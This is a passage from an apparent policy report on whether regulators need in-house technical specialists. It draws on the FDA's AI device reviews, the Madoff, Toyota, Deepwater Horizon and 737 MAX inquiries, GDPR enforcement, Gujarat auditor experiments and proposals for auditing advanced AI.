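The choice of whom to dismiss was not entirely random. AI teams had many recent hires because the number of AI devices was growing quickly, and rapid growth can slow reviews even if nobody leaves. Review times in the offices with the most probationary staff were therefore probably already following a different trend from those in other offices, as radiology's 2024 figures suggest.

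Several other things changed at about the same time. The April cuts removed support staff, so slower reviews might reflect the loss of administrators as much as the loss of data scientists. The number of 510(k) applications rose 12% in fiscal year 2025. The FDA also gave its staff AI tools meant to shorten scientific reviews, according to *FDA’s list of authorized AI-powered medical devices quietly grows* in Becker's Hospital Review. These tools could hide some of the harm from the cuts. In January 2026 the agency reissued its guidance on software that helps doctors make decisions, which affects how many such products need review.

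A better test would compare individual applications before and after their reviewer left, or follow the offices that lost the most specialists over several years. The FDA hasn't published the staff records needed for either comparison, but the draft fee deal for 2028 to 2032 would require it to report the device centre's headcount by office twice a year, according to MedTech Dive. The draft would also drop the current deal's specific hiring targets.

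Rebuilding will be slow. Boyd estimates that a new reviewer needs two to three years of training, so someone hired at the end of 2026 may not be fully effective until 2029. The FDA still had more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). It had appointed its first deputy commissioner for technology and AI two months earlier (Edwards, 2026, *Jared Seehafer Named FDA Deputy Commissioner for Tech & AI*), but a senior appointment does not replace the staff who review applications.

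### Weak evidence before the cuts

Even when the digital health unit was growing, the FDA authorised many AI devices with little public evidence that they worked well in practice. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) examined the public summaries of 130 devices. Firms had tested 126 of them only on previously collected data. The summaries for 93 devices did not report a test at more than one site, and only 17 summaries mentioned results for different demographic groups.

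*Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) reports a similar gap. Of 521 devices, 226 had no published clinical validation, which means testing the software on real patient data. Only 22 had gone through a randomised trial.

The FDA says its reviews include "an evaluation of appropriate study diversity", according to AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*. The FDA's statement and the studies' findings could both be true, because a firm may give reviewers confidential results that never appear in the public summary. The studies therefore show what doctors and patients can check, but are weaker evidence of what the reviewers saw.

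Recalls come closer to measuring outcomes. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee and colleagues (2025) checked 950 devices for later recalls. Sixty of the devices, about 6%, had 182 recalls between them, and about 43% of these recalls came within a year of authorisation. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause. Most of the recalls involved products without reported clinical validation, but so many AI devices lack reported validation that this alone doesn't show that better testing would have prevented the recalls. A recall can also mean that a product needed a software fix, not that it was dangerous.

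The law probably explains more of the weak evidence than a lack of expertise at the FDA does. About 96% of the AI devices that FDA Law Blog counted came through the 510(k) route, where a firm must show that its product is equivalent to an older one and often needs no new clinical trial. The law also requires the FDA to ask for the least burdensome information it needs to reach a decision. An FDA expert who wants a trial in five hospitals may therefore have no legal basis for requiring one.

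Reviewers do have some discretion, and their knowledge affects how well they use it. They can ask for clinical data when laboratory tests or old scans can't answer a specific question about safety or performance. When the FDA authorises a new type of device through the De Novo route, it can also set testing requirements that later products of that type must meet. A reviewer who knows how models fail in new hospitals can write a requirement that catches those failures in all later products, while one who doesn't may leave them untested.

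Generative AI, which produces text or images, will pose legal and technical problems for the FDA. By September 2026 the agency had not authorised any device that used it, according to The Medical Futurist. In August the agency published a discussion paper on the technology's "unique risks" and asked for comments (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*). A chatbot that answers any medical question has no single task on which to measure its accuracy, so reviewers would have to help design new tests. Some lawyers also doubt that the FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

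## How have regulators with few or no technical specialists performed?

Unlike the Food and Drug Administration, three other American regulators had few or no specialists in the relevant field when they faced a financial fraud, a suspected software fault and a dangerous oil well. The official inquiries that followed are the best record of what their staff did not know and what else went wrong.

### The Securities and Exchange Commission and Bernard Madoff

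The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices America's financial markets. For years it failed to notice that Bernard Madoff, a well-known New York stockbroker, was running a Ponzi scheme, in which a fraudster pays earlier investors with later investors' money. After Madoff confessed in December 2008, the agency's inspector general, David Kotz, investigated why it had missed the fraud.

The SEC had received detailed complaints and had carried out three examinations and two investigations. Corporate Law and Governance (2009) quotes Kotz's conclusion that none of them had been thorough and competent.

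Part of the problem was that staff did not understand the strategy Madoff claimed to use. He said he bought shares in large companies and limited his losses with options, which give their owner the right to buy or sell shares at a fixed price. In some cases the staff apparently couldn't follow the complex information in the complaints, according to *Inspector General Concludes Madoff Investigation Bungled*, a summary by the law firm Cooley.

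A specialist could have started by calculating how many options the fund's strategy required. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fund claims to protect $10bn of shares with options that each cover $50,000 of shares. It would need 200,000 options. If only 50,000 are outstanding on exchanges, the fund would have had to buy at least 150,000 privately, and an examiner could ask the sellers to confirm those trades.

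Other failures had little to do with financial knowledge. Several times SEC staff caught Madoff in a lie almost immediately but did not follow up, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Madoff's lies weren't scrutinized*. In May 2006 he attributed his returns to a perfect "gut feel" for the market. An examiner doesn't need to understand options to doubt that answer, or to ask someone other than Madoff for proof of the trades. At one point two SEC offices had open examinations of his firm, and neither knew about the other's examination.

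Kotz also looked for signs of capture. According to Insurance Journal (2009), he found no improper ties that had affected the SEC's work and concluded that an SEC official's romance with Madoff's niece had made no difference. Inexperience, narrow focus and poor management explain the failure better than capture does.

Cooley reports that many private firms looked at the same warning signs and decided not to invest with Madoff, even though they had no power to demand information. The comparison is rough, because the firms could decline to invest on a suspicion, while the SEC has to prove a fraud. But people who knew finance and had money at stake could evidently interpret the evidence. The SEC's incompetent examinations may even have done harm, since Madoff told investors about them and some were reassured.

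Kotz's own office hired outside experts to judge the quality of the examinations, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009). The SEC opened a new division for risk and financial analysis in 2009, and in 2010 it created specialist enforcement units, including one for investment funds. In 2011 it charged several hedge fund managers after screening funds for returns that did not fit their stated strategies. That check might well have flagged Madoff. However, the charges only measure enforcement activity, and nobody knows how many similar frauds the SEC still misses.

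### The road-safety regulator and Toyota

In 2009 and 2010 many Toyota drivers reported that their cars had sped up on their own. These cars used sensors and a computer, rather than a cable, to open the throttle when the driver pressed the pedal, so a software or electronic fault was a plausible explanation. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, had vehicle engineers and a test centre in Ohio but lacked the software specialists to rule out such a fault, so it asked NASA for help.

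NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) found no evidence that an electronic malfunction had caused large unintended accelerations, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. NHTSA's staff meanwhile looked for mechanical causes and checked whether the scenarios from the joint investigation could occur on real roads. The only causes the two agencies identified were pedals that stuck and pedals that became trapped, for example under a floor mat.

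Ray LaHood, the transportation secretary, went further than NASA's engineers, who warned that failing to find a fault does not prove that there is none. IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System* quotes him as declaring that "the verdict is in" and that there was no electronic cause, "period". But some software fails only when several rare events coincide, and a tester may never produce that combination.

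Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy that has worked for lawyers suing carmakers, objected that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to see how the two agencies had reached their conclusions. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury held Toyota liable for a fatal crash after a software expert criticised the company's throttle code.

NHTSA still did better than the SEC, because it recognised what it did not know and found people with that knowledge. The shortage of specialists certainly slowed NHTSA down and probably lost it some public trust, but it is less clear that the shortage led to a wrong answer.

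In 2012 a National Academies committee advised NHTSA to set up a standing panel of outside experts in electronics and software, because the agency could not expect to employ specialists in every relevant field. In 2014 General Motors began recalling cars with a faulty ignition switch that could shut off the engine and disable the airbags. NHTSA had considered reports of airbags failing to open years earlier, and later acknowledged that its staff had not understood how the airbags depended on the switch.

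NHTSA now also has to judge software that drives the car. It created a small office for automation safety in 2023, but the office lost several of its few specialists in the federal dismissals of February 2025. Their work is harder than testing a throttle because an automated car can pass every test and then meet a combination of roadworks, weather and pedestrians that nobody tried. An investigator therefore has to judge whether the maker's tests covered enough situations.

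### The Minerals Management Service and Deepwater Horizon

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) regulated the safety of offshore drilling when BP's Macondo well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010. The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people and began the largest marine oil spill in US history. Bob Graham, who co-chaired the presidential commission on the disaster, said the regulators "were consistently outmatched" and lacked in-house expertise, according to KUNC's *Oil Spill Commission Regulators Were Outmatched* (2011).

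For example, four days before the blowout, BP asked MMS for permission to set a cement plug 3,000 feet below the seabed, 2,000 feet deeper than the rules normally allowed. BP gave its reasons in 40 words, and MMS agreed within 90 minutes. BP wanted the extra depth so it could later install a part called a lockdown sleeve. The official who approved the change admitted he had no training or expertise in installing one, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011). The chief counsel's team later listed the deep plug among the decisions that increased the risk when a safer alternative was available.

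The office that handled the well had one drilling engineer, who reviewed several hundred permits a year. That April the office approved three successive applications that gave the wrong volume of cement, 26 barrels instead of the 60 that BP planned to pump. Some staff noticed risks in the well's design but kept quiet because they saw their job as checking compliance with specific rules. One feared that MMS would hold him responsible if a design he recommended caused problems.

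Inspectors had similar difficulties. MMS inspected the rig on 1 April and found no violations. It missed that parts of the blowout preventer, the stack of valves meant to seal a well in an emergency, had last been certified in 2000. The rules required a full inspection every three to five years, but the inspectors' checklist didn't include this requirement.

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) had 55 inspectors for more than 3,000 production facilities in the Gulf region, and no formal training or certification programme for them. *A New Horizon* (2010), by the Interior Department's Office of Inspector General, reported that only 39% of inspectors said they had received enough training to do the job well. Some relied on company representatives to explain the equipment they were inspecting. One inspector who had taken the certification course run by the bureau that oversees drilling on land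 said they had learned more in that year "than in 9 years with MMS".

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) struggled to recruit better-qualified people because oil companies paid more. One federal employee thought the industry had ten times the expertise that MMS could apply to containing a deepwater spill. When senior officials asked two inspectors what they would do if the government took over containing the oil, both said they would hire a major oil company, according to Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010).

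More expert inspectors probably would not have prevented the blowout. The crew's best chance to discover that the cement had failed was a negative pressure test, which involves lowering the pressure inside the well and watching whether oil or gas flows in. BP ran the test on the day of the disaster, and its managers on the rig misread the result. An inspector who visited once a month would probably not have been there. The chief counsel's team concluded that more inspectors on the rig would not have prevented the disaster and traced the technical failures to poor management at BP and its contractors.

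Expertise might have helped more earlier, when MMS wrote its rules. The rules did not require a negative pressure test or set any standard for the type of cement that BP used. But MMS sometimes failed to act on knowledge it already had. An MMS study in 2001 found that a second set of blades for cutting the drill pipe would make blowout preventers more reliable, yet in 2010 the rules still required only one set.

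Money and industry pressure help explain such inaction. MMS collected revenue from the drilling it regulated, and the industry had resisted stronger safety rules for years, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill. MMS could also fine a company at most $35,000 a day for a violation, while BP was paying about $533,000 a day for the rig. Stopping drilling for a day to fix a fault could therefore cost a company about 15 times the maximum daily fine.

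After the disaster, the government replaced MMS, added inspectors and began to require negative pressure tests. From the 2012 fiscal year, it also paid some key staff higher salaries. GAO's *Oil and Gas Oversight* (2016) reported that officials credited these efforts with filling vacancies, but that the Interior Department had never evaluated whether the higher pay worked. The new safety bureau still did not certify offshore inspectors six years after two oversight bodies recommended it. It had six full-time training staff, compared with 59 at the bureau for drilling on land.

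Safety seems to have improved. The National Academies found in 2023 that most of the Gulf's offshore industry had become considerably better at managing its largest risks, though progress was uneven and critical gaps remained (World Oil, *Offshore oil and gas risk management improved, but still lacking*, 2023). It is hard to tell how much the regulator contributed. A GAO official gave more credit to the safety bureau's regional employees than to its leaders, who had started several management reforms but completed none (Oil & Gas Journal, *GAO report finds BSEE leaders relied more on consultants than staff*).

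There has been no similar blowout since 2010, as Issues in Science and Technology's *Ten Years Into the Gulf Research Program* points out, but that is weak evidence of better regulation. If the chance of such a disaster had been a constant one in 40 each year, the Gulf would still have had a 72% chance of going the next 13 years without one.

### The trouble with learning from disasters

These cases came to light because something had gone wrong, or seemed to have. They therefore leave out regulators that had no specialists and no disaster, and regulators whose experts quietly prevented an accident. The investigations of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes have the same limitation.

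Looking only at disasters can make expertise seem more useful than it is. Suppose 80 of 100 regulators lack specialists, and one regulator in 20 suffers a disaster whether or not it has them, so expertise makes no difference. Four disasters would happen to regulators without specialists and one to a regulator with them. Someone who read only the five inquiries would learn that the regulator lacked specialists in 80% of disasters and might conclude that hiring experts prevents them. To see the mistake, they would also need to know about the other 95 regulators, 76 of which lacked specialists too.

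The same bias can hide the benefits of expertise. In March 2010, MMS staff refused BP's request to delay a scheduled test of the Macondo well's blowout preventer. Commissions investigate accidents, so they would not study a similar refusal that prevented one at another well.

After an accident, investigators also know which decision to examine. The New Orleans office received 2,136 applications to modify permits in 2009, up from 1,246 in 2005. BP's request to move the plug was one of many, and a specialist with the same workload might also have approved it, even though it looks alarming in hindsight.

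The inspector general made one comparison with a region that had no disaster, the Pacific. MMS had five inspectors there for 23 facilities, and 92% of inspections were unannounced, compared with under 3% in the Gulf. But with so few facilities, the Pacific region would probably have avoided a major blowout in 2010 even if MMS had inspected them badly.

Near misses could provide better evidence because they are more common than disasters. The Gulf had 79 reported losses of well control between 1996 and 2009. Researchers could check whether such incidents were rarer or less serious where more knowledgeable staff had reviewed the well. But the records would have to be much more complete. Before 2010, companies had no legal duty to report near misses. The United States also had the highest reported death rate in offshore drilling among comparable countries but the lowest reported injury rate,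 which suggests that many injuries went unreported.

### One law, many regulators

Europe's data protection authorities can be compared without starting from a disaster. They all enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, but they have very different numbers of technical specialists.

*Europe's governments are failing the GDPR* (Brave, 2020) gives the most detailed counts of regulators' technical investigators. It includes investigators whose training or role was mainly technical, which is close to the definition of a technologist. Brave makes a web browser that blocks advertising trackers, so it stood to gain from stricter enforcement against rivals such as Google, and it used the figures to accuse governments of giving their regulators too few resources.

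Germany had the most technical specialists, with 101, according to Global Trading. Britain, which still applied the GDPR at the time, had 22, about 3% of its data protection authority's staff, and Ireland had 21, according to Silicon UK's *GDPR ‘At Risk Of Failing’ Due To Lack Of Resources*. Seven authorities had two specialists or fewer, according to The Irish Times' *GDPR at risk of failing due to underfunding of regulators, study finds*.

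Ireland and Luxembourg have issued the largest fines, though Germany has the most specialists. Ireland fined Meta, Facebook's owner, €1.2bn in 2023, and Luxembourg's small authority fined Amazon €746m in 2021. German authorities' fines have been far smaller.

This doesn't show that specialists are useless, because the law gives these authorities different cases. When a company operates across the European Union, the authority in the country where it has its main European base usually takes the lead. That is Ireland for Facebook and Google, and Luxembourg for Amazon. In 2020 Ireland was leading 127 cases, about six for each of its specialists. Fines can also rise with a company's turnover, so a fine of 1% is €1bn for a company with a turnover of €100bn and €100,000 for one with a turnover of €10m.

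A large fine can also be partly the work of authorities other than the one that announces it. In the 2023 Meta case, Ireland had not proposed a fine. Other European authorities objected, and the board on which they all sit instructed Ireland to impose one. Some of the expertise and determination behind the decision may therefore have come from countries with no fines on their own records.

Germany's total is also less impressive than it looks, because its specialists are divided among a federal authority and those of 16 states, an average of about six each. A state authority investigating a large company might have fewer specialists than Ireland does, unless neighbouring states lend it theirs.

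Budgets and attitudes also differ. Half of Europe's authorities had less than €5m a year in 2020, while Britain's had €61m. An authority with more specialists therefore often has more lawyers and administrators too. According to the EU's rights agency, FRA (2024), the European Commission found in 2020 that countries understood and applied the GDPR differently. One authority might fine a company where another would issue a warning.

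Counting decisions instead of euros would remove the effect of company size, but it would favour authorities that handle simpler cases. Many complaints are about things like a shop's security camera or an unwanted marketing email, which a lawyer can often resolve without technical help. An authority with two specialists could decide hundreds of these cases while one with 20 spent three years working out how an advertising network shares data. A fairer comparison would match cases of similar difficulty and look at how long each authority took, whether it found the technical facts, and whether courts upheld its decision.

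## Can a regulator borrow, share or buy expertise instead of employing it?

A regulator short of specialists can get technical help without hiring anyone, as the US road-safety agency did when it asked NASA to examine Toyota's electronics. It can also let the regulated firm's engineers do part of the regulator's work, make the firm pay for an outside audit, share a team with other agencies, or consult panels, universities and contractors. These arrangements can supply knowledge that the regulator couldn't afford to keep on its payroll, but someone at the agency still has to decide what to ask for and whether to believe the answer.

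### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

The FAA must certify an airliner's design before airlines can carry passengers in it, and the law lets the agency delegate much of the checking. In 2004 GAO reported that about 13,600 outside people and organisations did 90% of the FAA's certification work, which ranged from examining pilots' health to checking aircraft. This let FAA staff concentrate on the most safety-critical tasks, such as certifying new and complex designs. Aviation authorities around the world delegate partly because a manufacturer's engineers know their product better than officials do. Delegation was at least compatible with very safe flying, since US airlines had only one passenger death from 2010 to 2018.

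The FAA used to appoint individual engineers to act for it, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created a programme that let companies such as Boeing appoint and manage the employees who would do this work. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing's managers became a buffer between these employees and the FAA's experts. The FAA had fewer enquiries to answer, but it also heard less from the people who knew most about the aircraft.

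Two 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS pushed the nose down. Specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities then examined how the FAA had approved the system, and published their findings in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

Boeing originally designed MCAS for high-speed turns. During flight tests, it extended the software to low speeds and made it much more aggressive, but didn't update its certification plans or preliminary safety assessment to describe the change. The description of the system was also spread across several documents. Boeing's engineers didn't consider MCAS new, partly because a military tanker already used a version of it.

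The FAA at first kept responsibility for reviewing the MCAS safety documents, then passed it to Boeing's representatives. Across the whole project, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 people, while Boeing's certification unit had about 1,500. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, and they also had to do the reviews the FAA had kept for itself, across five families of airliner. The review team concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently, and that the FAA's involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

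That judgement was made in hindsight, but it is plausible because the weaknesses were basic. MCAS did not compare sensors to reject a faulty reading. Boeing relied on pilots to notice and correct a failure, and assumed they would react to a runaway stabiliser within four seconds. The FAA had very few experts in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) who might have challenged that assumption.

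The House committee's staff found several cases in which Boeing's representatives did not pass on important safety information to the FAA because no rule required them to. Boeing paid and supervised these employees, and 39% of them said in a Boeing survey in November 2016 that they had experienced "undue pressure". More experts at the FAA would not have solved everything, since its managers sometimes overruled the specialists they had, as they did over the MAX's rudder cables and over lightning protection on the 787, another Boeing airliner.

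The review team considered extensive delegation safe if the FAA stayed sufficiently involved, while the committee's staff called the delegation to Boeing excessive. These views differ less than they seem to, because the committee's staff attributed much of the delegation to a shortage of FAA staff. With too few engineers, the FAA delegated more, so its engineers reviewed less of the aircraft and had less chance to find its faults.

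### What Congress required of the FAA's own staff

In December 2020 the U.S. Congress kept delegation but tried to make the FAA better informed. Its *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020) authorised $27m a year for three years to recruit and keep engineers, human factors specialists, software experts and other technical staff, which would pay for 135 people if each cost $200,000 a year. The Act also required the FAA to review whether its staff could understand new technologies, and to plan how to improve their expertise.

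Several of the Act's other provisions respond directly to what went wrong with MCAS:

- Manufacturers must tell the FAA how any system works, and how it could fail, if it can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the pilots. Knowingly breaking this rule can cost up to $1m per violation.
- The FAA may not delegate the safety review of a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about human behaviour behind it, unless the task is routine.
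- The FAA must approve each new company representative, which it had largely left to Boeing.

The FAA must also appoint safety advisers to stay in contact with the representatives, according to AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”*. The law prohibits companies from unduly pressuring representatives or giving them conflicting work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*.

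The new disclosures will help only if the FAA has people who can understand them. A month before Congress passed the law, GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2020) reported that the FAA did not regularly assess which skills its inspectors and engineers lacked, and that more than half of them would be eligible to retire by 2025. In the 2025 fiscal year the FAA hired 60 safety engineers and lost 91, according to AVweb's *FAA Calls For More Safety Inspectors, Engineers*. It planned to hire 90 in 2026, not quite enough to offset another year of such losses.

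The FAA's *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan* nevertheless describes an expanded engineering workforce, with new expertise in systems engineering. The FAA may have strengthened the teams that oversee manufacturers while losing engineers overall. Either way, five years after the law passed, the agency was still struggling to keep the staff that the law was meant to provide.

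### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An outside auditor's independence depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a different arrangement in a two-year randomised experiment with 473 plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

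About half of the plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers visited some of these plants soon after the audit and repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so the false reports came from bad incentives, not a lack of skill.

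Plants with the new audits also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the dirtiest plants cut it most. The experiment is unusually valuable because it measured the effect on pollution as well as on the audit reports. But it tested random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Honest reports probably also mattered because the regulator could close a plant that broke the rules.

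A second experiment in Gujarat suggests that a regulator with good auditors still benefits from its officials' own knowledge. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four economists report that the regulator doubled inspections at some plants but had to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance improved only slightly. The economists estimated that inspections of plants chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections, because officials had a good idea of which plants were worst.

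### Sharing a team

Agencies can share a specialist whom none of them could keep busy alone. If five small regulators each need an expert in recommendation algorithms for ten weeks a year, together they have enough work for one permanent post.

In 2020 France set up PEReN, a government unit that its regulators share. The unit's roughly 20 staff, most of them data scientists, work for the competition, privacy, media and telecoms regulators, among others. In 2022 PEReN helped the privacy regulator and a cryptographer at the École Polytechnique build a prototype age check for websites. The prototype hides the visitor's identity from the site, and hides the site from the service that confirms the visitor's age. In October 2024 the media regulator issued a standard that requires pornography sites to offer at least one age check with this kind of protection.

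The prototype made it harder to argue that such sites could not check ages privately, though it did not settle whether they should check them. Davies (2025), in *Who are Tech Experts and What Can They Bring to Competition Enforcement?*, makes the related point that project managers are good at noticing when someone has exaggerated how hard a task is. They could help a regulator judge a platform's complaint that a rule is too onerous.

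The European Commission opened the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency in April 2023 to help enforce the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. The centre belongs to the Commission's research service, and its staff test platforms' algorithms and examine companies' assessments of their own risks. Its influence on particular decisions is hard to trace. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120m, partly for faults in its advertising archive and for obstructing researchers who wanted data. Technical tests could help establish both problems, but the Commission did not say how much it relied on the centre's work.

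Sharing experts also has drawbacks. Two agencies may need the same expert at the same time, and a team inside a ministry may be poorly placed to investigate the government. Davies warns that technologists' knowledge can be "lost in translation" and recommends training them in law. That training is harder when they serve several agencies with different statutes.

Shared teams have not replaced permanent staff. Davies reports that Britain's competition authority has a data and technology unit of more than 80 people. The European Commission has appointed a chief technology officer for competition and added technologists to the team that enforces the Digital Markets Act.

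### Panels, universities and contractors

Advisory panels can bring together more kinds of experience than most agencies employ. The 2020 aviation law created one to examine safety at companies that certify their own large aircraft. Its 24 seats were for people from NASA, the FAA, unions, airlines and other manufacturers, as well as independent engineers and a lawyer. The panel could enter company premises and read unredacted records, but at least 18 members had to support a recommendation. It dissolved after publishing its report in February 2024, more than three years after the law passed, which is too long for a regulator with an open case to wait.

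The team that reviewed MCAS finished in only about five months, but it lacked the maintenance expertise to judge whether the aircraft's design suited maintenance crews. An agency therefore needs to know which skills a question requires before it appoints a panel to answer it.

Universities can supply specialists who do not depend on the regulated industry, but teaching and research limit the time they can give. Contractors are often available sooner, but they may also want work from the firms they assess. When they leave, they take much of what they have learned with them, so an agency that hires a different contractor for each case may have to pay each one to learn the same things.

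### Public or private auditors?

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes, eight in the United States and one in the European Union, to work out who should audit advanced AI. They divided an audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. Public bodies did more of this work in industries that scored high on "criticality". An audit is critical if the possible harm to outsiders is great, the risks are uncertain, the firm's claims are expensive to verify, or the information involved is sensitive.

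They turned this pattern into a three-step rule. A government first asks how critical the audit is. A public body should do highly critical audits or appoint the auditor. Firms should choose their own auditors only if the risks are well understood and the test is standardised. For less critical audits, the government next asks who has, or could build, the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently. Private auditors may be the better choice if there are many audits and they don't involve sensitive information. Finally, the government matches each audit to the type of auditor that best meets these needs.

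In the United States, private auditors check the security of radio devices, and the regulator checks only the auditors. For nuclear plant cybersecurity, public officials judge the evidence themselves. For AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests that need access to a model's inner workings, while private auditors could run standard benchmarks and review companies' procedures.

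The estimated number of people each US public body has for auditing varies widely, as does the share who are technical specialists.

| Audit | Staff at the public body | Technical specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation safety | 1,800 | 70–90% |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 70–90% |
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 40–60% |
| Securities | 30 | 0–20% |
| Power grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 70–90% |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | 70–90% |
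| Radio devices | Under 30 | 20–40% |

The comparison describes how governments have divided the work but does not measure whether the audits prevent harm. Stein and colleagues assume that a regime works well when the auditor's characteristics suit the industry's risks. Aviation shows the danger of relying on that assumption, because a government can follow the rule on paper and still leave the critical judgements to the firm. Stein and colleagues classify aviation as an industry where public bodies are heavily involved at every stage, yet Boeing's representatives did most of the certification tasks on the 737 MAX.

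### Competing private regulators

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, makes a more ambitious proposal, in which private bodies would do much of the regulating as well as the auditing. Governments would authorise several of these bodies to certify developers of the most advanced AI. Developers could choose whether to take part. Those that a private body certified as meeting a heightened standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused their models.

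Ball argues that a central government regulator would adapt too slowly to a technology whose capabilities become about ten times cheaper within a year. Nobody yet knows the best way to govern it, so Ball wants different bodies to compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. Because the scheme is voluntary, it would also have to offer developers something better than the existing system. Ball would regulate companies instead of individual models, since companies now change their models almost weekly.

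Gujarat's auditors competed for customers too, and the customers wanted clean reports. A private body that depends on developers for its income has a similar reason to be lenient. Ball recognises the danger of a "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards, with the government overseeing the private bodies. But officials must then be able to tell a rigorous certifier from a lax one. If they get this wrong, people harmed by a badly checked model might lose their right to sue its developer.

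The government could assign certifiers at random and pay them from a common fund, as in Gujarat, but developers would then lose the choice that makes certifiers compete. As a compromise, developers could choose their certifiers while government staff retest a random sample of the certified models. That would preserve some competition over methods and make lenient certification riskier, though the government would need its own testers.

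### How much knowledge must an agency keep?

Whether a regulator can rely on outside experts depends largely on whether someone can check their work by repeating it. Suppose an auditor takes 50 pollution readings and falsifies ten. If officials repeat ten readings chosen at random, they have about a 92% chance of catching at least one false one. If the auditor falsifies only two, the chance is about 36%. The officials must be able to take an accurate reading, but they do not need to know how to run the plant.

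The worst errors were in Boeing's assumptions, so the FAA needed someone who would ask what happened if a sensor failed at low speed while several alarms were sounding. Repeating Boeing's calculations would have been much less useful. The FAA also needed similar knowledge to decide what to delegate. Boeing didn't present MCAS as novel, so an FAA engineer would have had to recognise that it was.

Stein and colleagues suggest that an agency that only oversees private auditors can rely more on generalists, since it mainly assesses the auditors and their procedures. Their figures only partly support this. Few of the staff who oversee audits of radio devices are technical specialists, but most of those who oversee company auditors are, perhaps because it takes accounting expertise to notice that an accountant has done a poor job.

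A small agency could therefore aim for at least two people in each field where a missed error could cause serious harm, so that it doesn't lose the knowledge when one leaves. They should have done the kind of work they oversee and should keep doing some of it. Drug inspectors' results seemed to depend heavily on how many inspections they had done in the past year. The Joint Authorities Technical Review likewise suspected that some FAA engineers could not assess the MAX properly because they had not been involved enough. An agency might keep one test in ten for its own staff, even if a contractor would do it more cheaply.

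The review team also recommended that the FAA have enough experienced engineers that it never has to hand off a task for lack of them. Other agencies could apply the same standard to their contracts. An agency can still check the result of a test it outsourced because it was busy, but it will probably have to take the result on trust if nobody on its staff understands the test.

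## Does recruiting from industry bring knowledge or bias?

An agency that wants staff with experience in the work they oversee often has to hire from the firms it regulates. About three-quarters of the accountants who reviewed company filings at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had worked for a Big Four accounting firm, according to the McCombs School of Business's *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*. Such reviewers know how companies prepare their accounts and where to look for errors, but they may also be inclined to trust their former colleagues.

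Many officials also hope to work in the industry later, and economists have two theories about how this affects their work. According to the leniency theory, officials go easy on firms that might hire them. According to the skill theory, firms want to hire people who know the rules well and can handle difficult cases, so ambitious officials have a reason to be thorough and tough. The chance of a well-paid industry job may also attract better recruits to the agency.

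### Former employers

Kubic, Toynbee and Silva (2024), in *Conflicted Regulators*, studied the effect of past jobs using the employment histories of more than 250 SEC accountants and the results of over 19,000 reviews. They called a reviewer "connected" if he or she had once worked for the company's auditor. For example, a former Deloitte accountant was connected when reviewing a Deloitte client but not a KPMG client. The tie is indirect because the SEC was reviewing the client's accounts, not Deloitte itself.

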